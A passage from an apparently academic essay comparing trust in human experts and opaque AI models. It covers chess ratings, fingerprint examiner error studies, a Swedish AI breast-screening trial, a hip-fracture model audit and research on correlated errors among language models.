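Justifications of single decisions can also fail to reveal a fault that appears only across many of them. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A doctor could have written a sound justification for nearly every patient the algorithm selected, since they were ill and would benefit, but none of those justifications would have mentioned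 the people it wrongly passed over. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to a design decision, the choice of what to predict, and estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

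## Whether experts are trusted on their track records

If track records justify trust in experts (premise 2), someone should have measured those records, and they should be good enough to justify that trust. Professions differ greatly in this respect. Chess players have public ratings, but patients rarely see a doctor's results, and fingerprint examiners worked for about a century before anyone properly tested how often they were wrong.

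### What a chess rating predicts

On the first day of each month, the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), publishes an updated list of players' ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how many points the stronger player will score against the weaker, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that comes close to the official tables:

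P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the stronger player's lead in rating points and P is the share of the points she is expected to score. In the official table, P is 0.64 for a lead of 100, 0.76 for 200 and 0.92 for 400. Because a draw earns half a point, P is not the chance of winning. A player with a lead of 200 could score 76 points in 100 games with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

FIDE also corrects ratings after each game. It subtracts the player's predicted score from her actual score and multiplies the difference by a factor K, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. If a player rated 2500 meets one rated 2300, she gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 2.6 for a draw or 7.6 for a defeat. These changes cancel out as long as she keeps scoring 76% against such opponents, but her rating falls if her play gets worse. At this value of K, new results largely replace old ones in a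 player's rating after about 75 games.

Chess ratings have not always predicted results accurately. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recalls his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments, in which the results did not follow FIDE's table of expected scores. FIDE compressed its rating scale in March 2024 after its own review. But anyone with the results could discover the fault, and most professions offer no such check.

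Chess therefore fits premise 2 well. A student who accepts a grandmaster's view of a quiet position, where no proof is available, can point to thousands of recorded games as her reason. Players also accept a chess program's evaluation of a move they don't understand because the program beats everyone, so they have largely accepted the parity argument's conclusion for chess already.

### Doctors have no ratings

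*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats chess ratings as a rare standardised measure of expertise. Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for his studies of skilled professionals, wrote the article to find out where they disagreed. In their field studies, Klein and his colleagues usually identify experts by asking other people in the profession. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, they regard that captain as the expert.

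Patients choose doctors by referral, reputation and credentials, and seldom use doctors' results even when these are public. In the 1990s, Pennsylvania published a guide to death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1998) surveyed 474 people who had had bypass surgery there and found that only 12% had known about the guide before the operation. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had much effect on their choice.

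This doesn't refute premise 2, which is about what justifies trust, not what patients have in mind. A patient may be right to trust a surgeon with good results even if she has never seen them. A strict reliabilist would add that nobody needs to have measured the results, as long as they are good. But that defence doesn't help the parity argument, which relies on track records, because a track record is by definition measured. Few people would accept an untested model on the grounds that it might happen to be reliable.

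Measuring every doctor's results would help less than one might expect, because many records are too short. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from women who include 25 with cancer in a year, and she finds 20 of the cancers. A model finds 400 of 500. Both have a sensitivity of 80%, but chance affects the radiologist's figure much more. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which true rates are reasonably compatible with a count, shows how much:

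centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cancers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| | Radiologist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 20 of 25 | 400 of 500 |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Centre of the interval | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| Half-width | 15.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 95% interval | 61% to 91% | 76% to 83% |

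The radiologist might be missing as few as one cancer in eleven or as many as two in five. If about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer, she has to read mammograms from more than 8,000 women to encounter 25 cases, and someone has to trace the cancers she missed before anyone knows there were 25. At 25 cases a year, she would need 20 years to match the length of the model's record. A four-in-five chance of telling a radiologist who finds 80% of cancers from one who finds 70% would require about 290 cancers for each, or nearly 12 years of work.

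Her record on healthy women is much more informative. If she recalls 10% of the 8,000 or so who don't have cancer, her true recall rate for such women is almost certainly within a percentage point of that. A hospital can therefore learn quickly whether she raises too many false alarms, but only slowly whether she misses too many cancers.

The model's record can also include few cancers of a particular type. If only 25 of its 500 cancers were of a rare type, its interval for that type is as wide as the radiologist's. But the developers can retest the model on the same images whenever they change it. A hospital could narrow the gap by testing its radiologists on a large set of old cases with known answers. Without such tests, anyone who trusts a particular radiologist because of results is mostly relying on the results of radiologists in general.

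### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein offer a way to judge experts whose results nobody has counted. They argue that an expert's intuition is likely to be skilled when her environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and she has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

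Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, the same patterns recur, and a player who misjudges a position usually finds out within hours. Radiology meets the first, since tumours alter tissue in recurring ways, but the feedback is uneven. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests soon reveal the mistake, but a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more, perhaps at another hospital, and the radiologist may never hear about it.

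Clinicians' expertise varies by task. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular overall, but an earlier review by James Shanteau lists physicians and nurses among the professions that show real expertise in some activities and not in others. A family doctor sees coughs every day and quickly learns how they turn out, but she has far less practice with serious infections, which affected only about one child in 185 in the Flemish study of gut feelings. Her confidence is not a good guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one.

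Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His track record would have looked excellent. A track record justifies trust only if the expert did not cause the outcomes, and the same is true of a model whose predictions change how people are treated.

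These conditions show only that skill could develop, not that a particular doctor or model has acquired it, so they are better suited to deciding whom to test than to replacing the test. If they were enough to justify trusting experts without measured results or reasons, they could justify trusting a model too. A model receives a correction after each training example and sees far more examples than any doctor. The corrections are only as good as the labels, however, and the hospital algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for need learned from the wrong ones.

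### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have long compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, in which most of the experts were clinical psychologists and the outcomes included academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but their predictions were more accurate in almost every study.

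Later meta-analyses reached a similar but more moderate conclusion. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In their most rigorous set of studies, formulas had an advantage of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The researchers expressed this as a 13% gain in accuracy, which would mean, for example, 53 correct predictions instead of 47.

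The advantage was larger in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared experts with formulas that combined the same kinds of information about job applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, and the experts' at 0.28.

Inconsistency explains much of the experts' disadvantage. Lewis Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then used regression to model each clinician's judgments, much as researchers later did with the Plymouth doctors. On new cases, these models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each model used only the weights its clinician gave the test scores, but it applied them the same way every time.

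Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that experts are incompetent. The formulas did best relative to experts where cues were weak and outcomes hard to predict, though they were still often wrong. People usually find a strong, simple cue if they have enough practice and feedback, so a formula then has less to add.

This research gives premise 3 some support, since it shows that a mechanical method can match or beat an expert. But most of the formulas were simple enough to write on one line, and anyone could see how much each factor counted, so their success doesn't show that opaque models deserve trust. Where a short formula does as well as a neural network, a hospital can use the formula and get an explanation without losing accuracy.

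The results are also a problem for premise 2. Shanteau's list of professions with generally poor performance includes court judges, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers, and society still relies on all of them. If people relied on these experts because of their measured accuracy, formulas should have replaced many of their judgments decades ago. Formulas did replace human judgment in personal loans, where Kahneman and Klein think the decisions have become fairer, faster and cheaper. Elsewhere, people either trust these experts for other reasons or trust them more than they should.

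### Fingerprint examiners and the black box

Courts trusted fingerprint examiners long before anyone had measured the examiners' accuracy. A crime scene usually yields a latent print, which is often partial or smudged. The examiner picks out features in it, compares them with a clear print from a known person and decides whether both prints came from the same finger. Examiners had no uniform rule for making that decision. Some required a set number of matching features, such as eight or twelve, and others relied on their overall judgment.

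*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how much people trusted fingerprinting. In 1984, the Department of Justice called it infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. In an online experiment, mock jurors estimated that an examiner would wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

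In 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, which turned out to be wrong. The examiners had found some real similarities, and Mayfield's print then led them to see further features in the crime-scene print that were not there. FBI scientists later found that examiners changed the features they had marked in more than 90% of identifications after seeing the known print.

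Knowledge of a case can also change an examiner's answer. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had judged to match five years earlier, and led them to believe that these were the prints from the Madrid error. Four of the five no longer declared a match.

PCAST concluded that researchers should test such experts as they would test an opaque device, because nobody can inspect the "black box" in an examiner's head. Researchers should give many examiners many pairs of prints with known answers and count the mistakes. The advisers rejected training, certification and professional experience as substitutes for such tests. They pointed out that pseudosciences also have professional societies and certificates, and that casework teaches examiners little about their accuracy because the right answer is usually unknown.

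The advisers found only two suitable studies of fingerprints. In the first, which the FBI helped to run, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the non-matching pairs realistic, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for prints that closely resembled the latent ones. The second was a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police.

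| Study | False matches among definite answers | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade without suspected clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The last column gives the upper end of a 95% confidence range. PCAST objected to leaving out the 35 suspected clerical errors because it considers after-the-fact exclusions inappropriate in a validation study. Even the better result is about 9,000 times the error rate the mock jurors imagined. Examiners were less reliable at recognising true matches, and their sensitivity in the FBI study was 92.5%.

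Later tests gave broadly similar results. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". A palm print study of 226 examiners, summarised in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, found a false match rate of 0.7% and a false exclusion rate of 9.5%.

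Examiners may perform differently in ordinary casework than on a test. They knew that researchers were testing them, which tends to make people more careful, and they had no details of a crime that might sway them. But laboratories often have a second examiner check a match. The Department of Justice suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would turn 1 in 604 into about 1 in 365,000. PCAST replied that this assumes the two make mistakes independently, whereas both may misjudge a difficult pair. In the FBI study, though, five of the six false matches involved pairs that most other examiners had correctly excluded, so an independent check would probably catch many errors.

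Prosecutors and the FBI disputed the standard itself. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) complained that the advisers had imposed their criteria without citing any authority. The FBI (2016) objected that they had not said how many studies would be enough. The FBI's objection is reasonable, since two studies whose error rates differ by a factor of 25 don't settle how accurate the method is. But that disagreement is a reason for more testing, and neither objection includes another way to find out how often examiners are wrong.

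Even a good study measures the accuracy of the profession, not of the particular examiner who testifies. The FBI study's 3,628 comparisons amount to about 21 per examiner, and an examiner who made no mistakes in 21 comparisons could still have an underlying false match rate as high as 13%. Individual differences can be large. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a similar test of people who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns, 80% of the 173 participants made no errors on bullets and 79% made none on cartridge cases, while a small number of examiners made most of the mistakes.

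Bitemark analysts and fingerprint examiners both had a professional board and certificates, so before their methods were tested, an outsider could not have told from these credentials which group deserved trust. When 38 certified bitemark analysts looked at photographs of 100 injuries, they all agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. In another test, ten certified analysts wrongly matched bites to a set of teeth about one time in six. PCAST judged fingerprint analysis valid, with a substantial error rate, and bitemark analysis far from valid.

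PCAST's standard for a human expert is close to the one that the parity argument proposes for a model. It requires a method to be validated by counting right and wrong answers, and no explanation can replace that count. In each case, PCAST also wants examiners to explain in writing which features they selected and how they compared them. But it prefers automated methods, including ones based on machine learning, because they can give more consistent results and developers can test them on millions of pairs. A person who accepts this standard can't reject a fingerprint program as a method merely because nobody can follow its workings, but she could ask for a comparable account of the features behind each match. She would also have to distrust any human expert whose accuracy nobody had tested, however long the expert's career.

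### Breast screening with AI

The best recent evidence for premise 3 comes from MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, the areas the program marked as suspicious. They decided which women to recall, so the trial did not test the program on its own.

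Screening found 338 women with cancer in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. The share of women with false alarms was similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a clear result. In the final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

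This is a much better record than any single radiologist has, and it comes from real patients whom the researchers followed until missed cancers had time to appear. It justifies relying on the combination of program and radiologists that the trial tested. A hospital that removed the radiologists could not claim the same record, which follows from London's demand for testing on the task in question. The trial can't show how many of the program's mistakes the radiologists corrected, or how many of the radiologists' mistakes the program prevented.

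Tests of models alone usually use old images. Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a commercial program 120 mammograms from a test that British screening staff take to check their skills, and compared its results with those of 552 human readers. At the setting the developer recommended, the program found 84% of the cancers and the readers found 90% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The program correctly cleared 89% of the normal cases, compared with 76% for the readers. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a model alone, at least on test images. The evidence from patients is stronger, but it comes from radiologists working with a model.

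### What the trust rests on

People trust a chess master because of her record, but they trust a doctor mainly because of credentials, which partly substitute for a record. Medical schools and licensing boards set examinations with known answers, supervisors watch trainees treat patients, and colleagues notice some mistakes. A patient who relies on a licence indirectly relies on these checks, even if nobody has calculated the doctor's accuracy.

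If credentials matter only as signs of accuracy, premise 2 holds in a weaker form, and a model's large, well-tested record is better evidence of accuracy than an expert's licence. That would support trusting the model more than the expert on the tested task. But a licence also covers work outside that task. A radiologist reading a mammogram may notice that the image is of the wrong patient, or that an implant hides part of the breast. A model's record on 500 cancers isn't evidence of how it handles such cases unless the testers included them.

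Some of the trust probably rests on neither track records nor signs of them. Patients may rely on a doctor because she can answer questions or lose her licence for negligence, or just because relying on doctors is normal. If answering questions or facing sanctions helps justify the trust, premise 2 is incomplete, and a model can't earn the same trust by accuracy alone. If the trust is only a habit, it doesn't justify relying on the doctor, so it can't justify relying on a model either. Bitemark analysts were trusted out of habit for decades, and the right response to their poor test results was to stop relying on the analysts.

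## Shared cognition and the predictability of errors

Suppose a radiologist and a model have equally good track records, and a hospital has to decide how far to trust each with the next patient. Under Premise 4, nothing else about them should affect the decision. Hill disagrees. He grants that a model can give reasons as good as a person's, but he thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are more "stable, uniform, and safe" than those behind a model's.

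Hill's main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that an AI might find a strange way to follow its instructions and turn the universe into paper clips. We can't see into a factory manager's mind either, but we don't expect him to do that. Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that bias is not unique to machines, and that compulsory software upgrades could do for models what continuing education does for professionals. Hill accepts this as a reply to the worry that models will copy human prejudices, but he thinks it doesn't answer the worry that they will develop new ones and hide them better.

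He does not object to machines as such. He thinks there might be no relevant difference between opaque AI and people if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly and behaved as predictably as people do. He also would not entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who varied as much as AI systems do.

Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency, but the same difference would affect track records. A record covers only past cases, so anyone relying on it must assume that the expert or model will handle the next case in much the same way. If people understand a radiologist's weaknesses better than a model's, the same record justifies more confidence in the radiologist. This argument holds only if people make mistakes that others can predict, keep making the same kinds of mistakes from year to year, and avoid the kind of disasters a model might cause.

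### Guessing where a record stops

When a radiologist with an excellent record on adults has to read a scan of a small child, her colleagues may have no figures for her work on children, but they can imagine reading the scan themselves and notice what they would find hard. As long as her difficulties resemble theirs, they can anticipate her errors without knowing how she recognises a tumour. Even a patient can anticipate some of them, since he knows that tired people make mistakes and that faint things are hard to see.

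People make similar guesses about models, although they have less reason to expect a resemblance. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

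For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations about the second. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well which answers would change expectations, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well people would judge where eight language models could be trusted. Their score gave credit for confidence in answers that turned out right and for doubt about answers that turned out wrong. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, had the best score, 0.569. When they weighted the score for high-stakes uses, in which a person relies on a model only if she is at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, though the best was only 0.392.

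A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still be less useful to its users. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. After a few trials, a student uses the first only for arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. She assumes the second can do all three, uses it equally for each, and gets a wrong answer a third of the time.

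Real models had gaps like this. Llama 2 could work out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, but fail an almost identical question. A teacher who saw a pupil answer the first question correctly would reasonably expect him to get the second right too.

These models are now several generations old, and people who use newer ones every day may have learned where those fail. But experience doesn't always correct such expectations. In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Neither experiment shows that people judge the limits of human experts better, and patients may also assume that a brilliant surgeon gives good advice about diet.

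### Whether people and networks err on the same images

If people could foresee a model's mistakes by imagining the task, the model should find the same cases hard. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues devised a test of this for image recognition. Two observers with equal accuracy may fail on entirely different images, so the researchers counted how often both were right or both were wrong, then subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

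expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. If each classifies 80% of the images correctly, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

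Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with networks trained on ordinary photographs. In one experiment, each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

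Part of the gap comes from the measure, because unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. On silhouettes, for example, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. Even if people had also recognised every silhouette that a network got right, κ could not have exceeded 0.56. With this problem in mind, Klein, Meven and colleagues reanalysed later data on 52 models in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). They concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between models could be due to chance.

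Newer models are much better at recognising distorted images, perhaps partly because they learn from huge collections of web pictures that already include blur and visual noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 19 people and 58 vision models on new distortions that such collections were unlikely to contain, such as pictures rebuilt from hundreds of smaller, unrelated ones. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between models and people was still only about 0.15 to 0.45. The two experiments used different images, so the rise from 0.07 in 2020 doesn't measure progress.

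Models also differ from people in how they read charts and use language. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) used six tests of how well people read graphs and found that every model's pattern of errors was reliably different from people's. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people and language models extend a new linguistic pattern in quite different ways. This evidence supports Hill on similarity, at least for these tasks, and a model that is as accurate as a person can still fail where a person would not expect it to.

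### A hip-fracture detector that beat the radiologists

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) looked for unexpected failures in a model with an excellent record. The model had learned to detect hip fractures by training on 45,786 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The researchers tested it and five radiologists on another 400 X-rays from the same hospital, half of them with fractures.

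The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. AUC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen intact hip, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The model missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, and no doctor in the study did better on either count.

The comparison slightly disadvantaged the radiologists, because the researchers counted a fracture as detected only if the radiologist called it definite. When they also accepted less certain answers, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. But the model satisfied premise 3 for this hospital's X-rays under either scoring method.

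A radiologist then examined every X-ray that the model had got wrong and found that abnormal bones were unusually common among them. Six of the 400 X-rays showed severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts bone growth. The model got half of these six wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. Six cases are too few to establish an error rate for abnormal bones, but a hospital could use them to decide what to test next.

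The model also missed a fracture in which the broken parts of the bone had moved well out of place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this an "inhuman error" because people would find such a case easy. The error could not have been predicted from the averages. For moderately and severely displaced fractures, the model had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.990 and 0.946 for the radiologists. A model with an AUC that high can still miss a fracture because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. A fracture can score higher than almost every intact hip and still fall below the model's threshold for flagging a fracture.

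To look for a cause, the researchers used heat maps, which show roughly which parts of an image influenced the output. The model seemed to rely on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, which forms part of a curve that radiologists also check. In the X-ray it got wrong, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve on the inside. This may explain the mistake, though the researchers warn against concluding much from one error, and heat maps can be misleading.

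A larger problem appeared when the researchers tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. Its AUC was still 0.980, so it ranked the X-rays nearly as well as before, but the scores had shifted. At the alarm level chosen for Adelaide, the model found only 30 of the 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. Lowering the alarm level from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity above 95% again, but the model then cleared 87.8% of the intact hips instead of all of them. A radiologist who moved from Adelaide to California would be unlikely to start missing a quarter of all hip fractures for no reason that she or her new colleagues could see.

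This is the best medical evidence here for Hill's view, but it also shows that people can discover a model's weaknesses without understanding how it works. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), a companion paper, recommends that hospitals and developers look for patterns in a model's errors, test it on particular groups of patients and try to make it fail. Colleagues can guess some of a radiologist's weaknesses without an audit, but a hospital needs one to find a model's. After the audit, the hospital may know more about the model's weaknesses than about the radiologist's.

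### What radiologists miss and dispute

Human mistakes can be hard to foresee too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

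A program that marks nodules would not have reported the gorilla either, and missing it would not harm a patient. But Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with a breast tumour about nine centimetres across, which 66% of 50 radiologists missed while searching a scan for lung nodules. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of problems, only 3% missed it.

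Most people would not have predicted these results by imagining themselves in the radiologist's place, so shared cognition is a less reliable guide than Hill suggests. However, psychologists had already found the same kind of blindness in volunteers who failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes in a video, and that finding turned out to apply to radiologists. Findings about one neural network seldom carry over so well to a network built for a different task. A simple instruction to look for other problems also prevented most of the radiologists' mistakes.

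Radiologists also differ from one another more than "uniform" suggests. Joann Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten of them the same 150 mammograms. Individual radiologists would have sent between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer straight on to further tests, and between 11% and 65% of the women without it. A healthy woman's chance of a false alarm could therefore be about six times as high with one radiologist as with another. A patient who knows what mistakes radiologists generally make still knows little about how cautious her own radiologist is.

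### When every reader makes the same mistake

Disagreement between readers is useful because one can catch what another misses. Suppose three readers each miss 20% of cancers and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss a particular cancer is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so together they would miss 8 out of 1,000 cancers. If a hospital instead runs three copies of one model that misses 20% of cancers, all three miss the same ones, and the hospital would miss 200 out of 1,000.

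Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes. Klein and colleagues show that when two judges are equally accurate, κ has a simple interpretation. It is as if the second judge copied the first one's result in a share κ of the cases and decided independently in the rest. If each misses a share *m* of cancers, the chance that both miss a particular one is

m × [κ + (1 − κ) × m]

The table applies this formula to two readers who each miss 20%, using the κ values that Geirhos and colleagues found for pictures with conflicting shapes and textures.

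| Pair of readers | κ | Cancers both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent readers | 0 | 4.0% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 9.3% |
| Two different networks | 0.71 | 15.4% |
| Two copies of one network | 1 | 20.0% |

These percentages are only an illustration, since mammograms may give quite different values of κ. But they show a drawback of similarity. A colleague who finds the same cases hard as a radiologist does can guess where the radiologist will go wrong, but she is also likely to go wrong there herself. A model that fails on cases where radiologists would not expect it to is harder to predict but makes a better second reader. This is a reason to combine the model with a radiologist, as in the Swedish screening trial, rather than use it alone. A hospital that follows up every case flagged by either reader will find more cancers, but it will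 also have more false alarms.

Recent language models make similar mistakes, although Hill describes AI as diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more often than chance. A hospital should worry more that the most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

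*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rough comparison with people possible. The researchers asked GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

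(1 + 2r) / 3

Averaging all three models removes only 15% of the variance when *r* is 0.77, compared with 53% when *r* is 0.2, which is typical of people.

Larger groups of models don't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models by having them vote on each answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. By comparison, the majority of 15 independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right more than 99% of the time.

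Asking one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Shared errors matter even when the average record is good. Suppose a country replaces 500 radiologists with one model that misses the same share of cancers, but in different patients. Before, a woman whose cancer one radiologist had missed could go to another hospital and might well get a different answer, but now every hospital uses the same model and gives her the same answer.

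Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors may not account for the whole difference. But people can't tell from a model's track record alone how many other decision-makers will repeat its mistakes, and premise 4 overlooks this relevant difference.

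### Whether a judge stays the same

An individual expert's judgment can vary from one reading to the next, even though Hill is right that the minds of our species change slowly. Hani Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) asked experienced radiologists to reread scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with one another's earlier reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

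An unaltered model is more consistent than a human expert. An image classifier normally gives the same scan the same score in January and June, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Language models can vary more because their output is usually partly random, but developers can measure the variation by asking the same question many times.

Stability also makes large tests worthwhile. If a person or model handles *n* cases without a particular kind of failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of that failure at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1 in 2,700 for a radiologist who reads 8,000 mammograms in a year, and 3 in a million for a model tested on a million. No radiologist could read a million mammograms, and her judgment would change during the years she spent trying.

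The result applies only to the version tested and to cases like those in the test. A company can replace a model overnight, and the new one may behave differently even if it scores better overall, as happened with OpenAI's Astra, whose written reasoning became harder to monitor. A hospital can deal with this by refusing updates until it has rerun its tests. A change in the cases is harder to deal with. The hip-fracture model was the same at Stanford as in Adelaide, but the X-rays were different and its alarm level no longer suited them. A radiologist can notice that images from a new scanner look different and slow down, whereas with a fixed model someone else has to notice.

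### The worst possible error

A track record usually shows the number of mistakes but not their severity. Suppose an expert is wrong in 2% of decisions and a model in 1%, and each ordinary mistake does one unit of harm. Over 1,000 decisions, the expert does 20 units of harm and the model does 10. Now suppose that one in 10,000 of the model's decisions is also a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. This adds an average of 100 units per 1,000 decisions, which makes the model more than five times as harmful as the expert. But a test with 1,000 cases would have a 90% chance of including no disaster, so the model would probably have the better record.

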